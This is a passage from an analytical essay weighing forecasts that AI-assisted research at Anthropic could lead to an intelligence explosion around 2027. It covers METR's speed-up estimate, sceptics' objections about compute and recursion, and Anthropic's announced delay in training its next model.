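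The dates are close together, but the methods share most of their evidence. Two or three of them use Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity, and another uses Anthropic's ratings of how much its AI does. If the staff misjudge how much AI helps them, several of these dates are wrong for the same reason. Davidson's model assumes the software-only explosion that the compute sceptics dispute.

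The February 2027 result needs particular caution. Fewer than 4% of the model's simulated futures pass the filter, and in those AI was already unusually good at research. In the median case, AI's research taste in September 2026 matched that of a median human researcher. That is hard to reconcile with the models' failure to design useful evaluations in METR's tests that autumn, though Anthropic's unreleased models may be better. Filtering also assumes that the model is sound and that the world is one of its rarer outcomes, but a result so unlikely under the model is a reason to suspect the model itself.

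It could equally be a reason to doubt METR's estimate. Someone who fully trusted the 4% would need evidence 24 times as likely with the speed-up as without it before considering the speed-up as likely as not. An estimate that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 is probably weaker evidence than that. Lifland and colleagues evidently trusted their model much less, which is sensible, but it gives them less reason to rely on the model's filtered version.

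### What the sceptics say

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that two employees of Anthropic's competitors, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, doubted METR's findings. The objections were that the public report lacks empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than the models' capabilities.

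The complaint about rigour is fair for outsiders, who can see the estimate of 1.9 and its interval but not most of the evidence for AI's share of it, the share that matters for an intelligence explosion. But METR's researchers saw that evidence and were willing to change their minds because of it.

METR's data address part of the objection about compute. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and steady growth in training compute should have kept progress at its old rate. But a company also spends compute on experiments and on running the AI agents that help with research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, and more revenue pays for more chips. If the speed-up depends on spending ever more on running agents, AI is still causing it, but it would fade if the supply of chips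 stopped growing. METR's assessment would then provide little evidence on whether software alone could sustain an explosion.

Todd's figures also show how aggregate trends can mislead. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. METR's index covers a single company, so it avoids this problem but can't show that the whole industry is moving twice as fast.

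The essay in Hyperdimensional objects more to the alarm than to the measurement. It distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input to its own production, from strong recursion, and argues that people have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Researchers have long used AI to improve AI. This usefully corrects headlines about machines that build themselves, but it doesn't make the forecasts less likely, because the AI Futures Project's simplest extrapolations require only that the current kind of AI-assisted progress continue.

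By contrast, thezvi was surprised that anyone found the report surprising. He had already concluded that progress was accelerating, and he cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Todd's extrapolation uses the same data as the third method in the AI Futures Project's table, so it is not independent evidence for the date.

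### The assumption that nobody slows down

Anthropic soon tested the forecasts' condition. On 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that it would delay the start of training for its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei also wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

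Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can verify the delay, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. The prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

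A delay of six weeks would hardly change a forecast for 2027, and the 14-day rule might not either, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days could matter much more. The three unreleased models that METR examined finished training within about four months. If a new model arrived every six weeks, researchers would always be working with one that was one or two generations old. The wait would also recur with every generation, much like the six months needed to make new chips in Yudkowsky's series.
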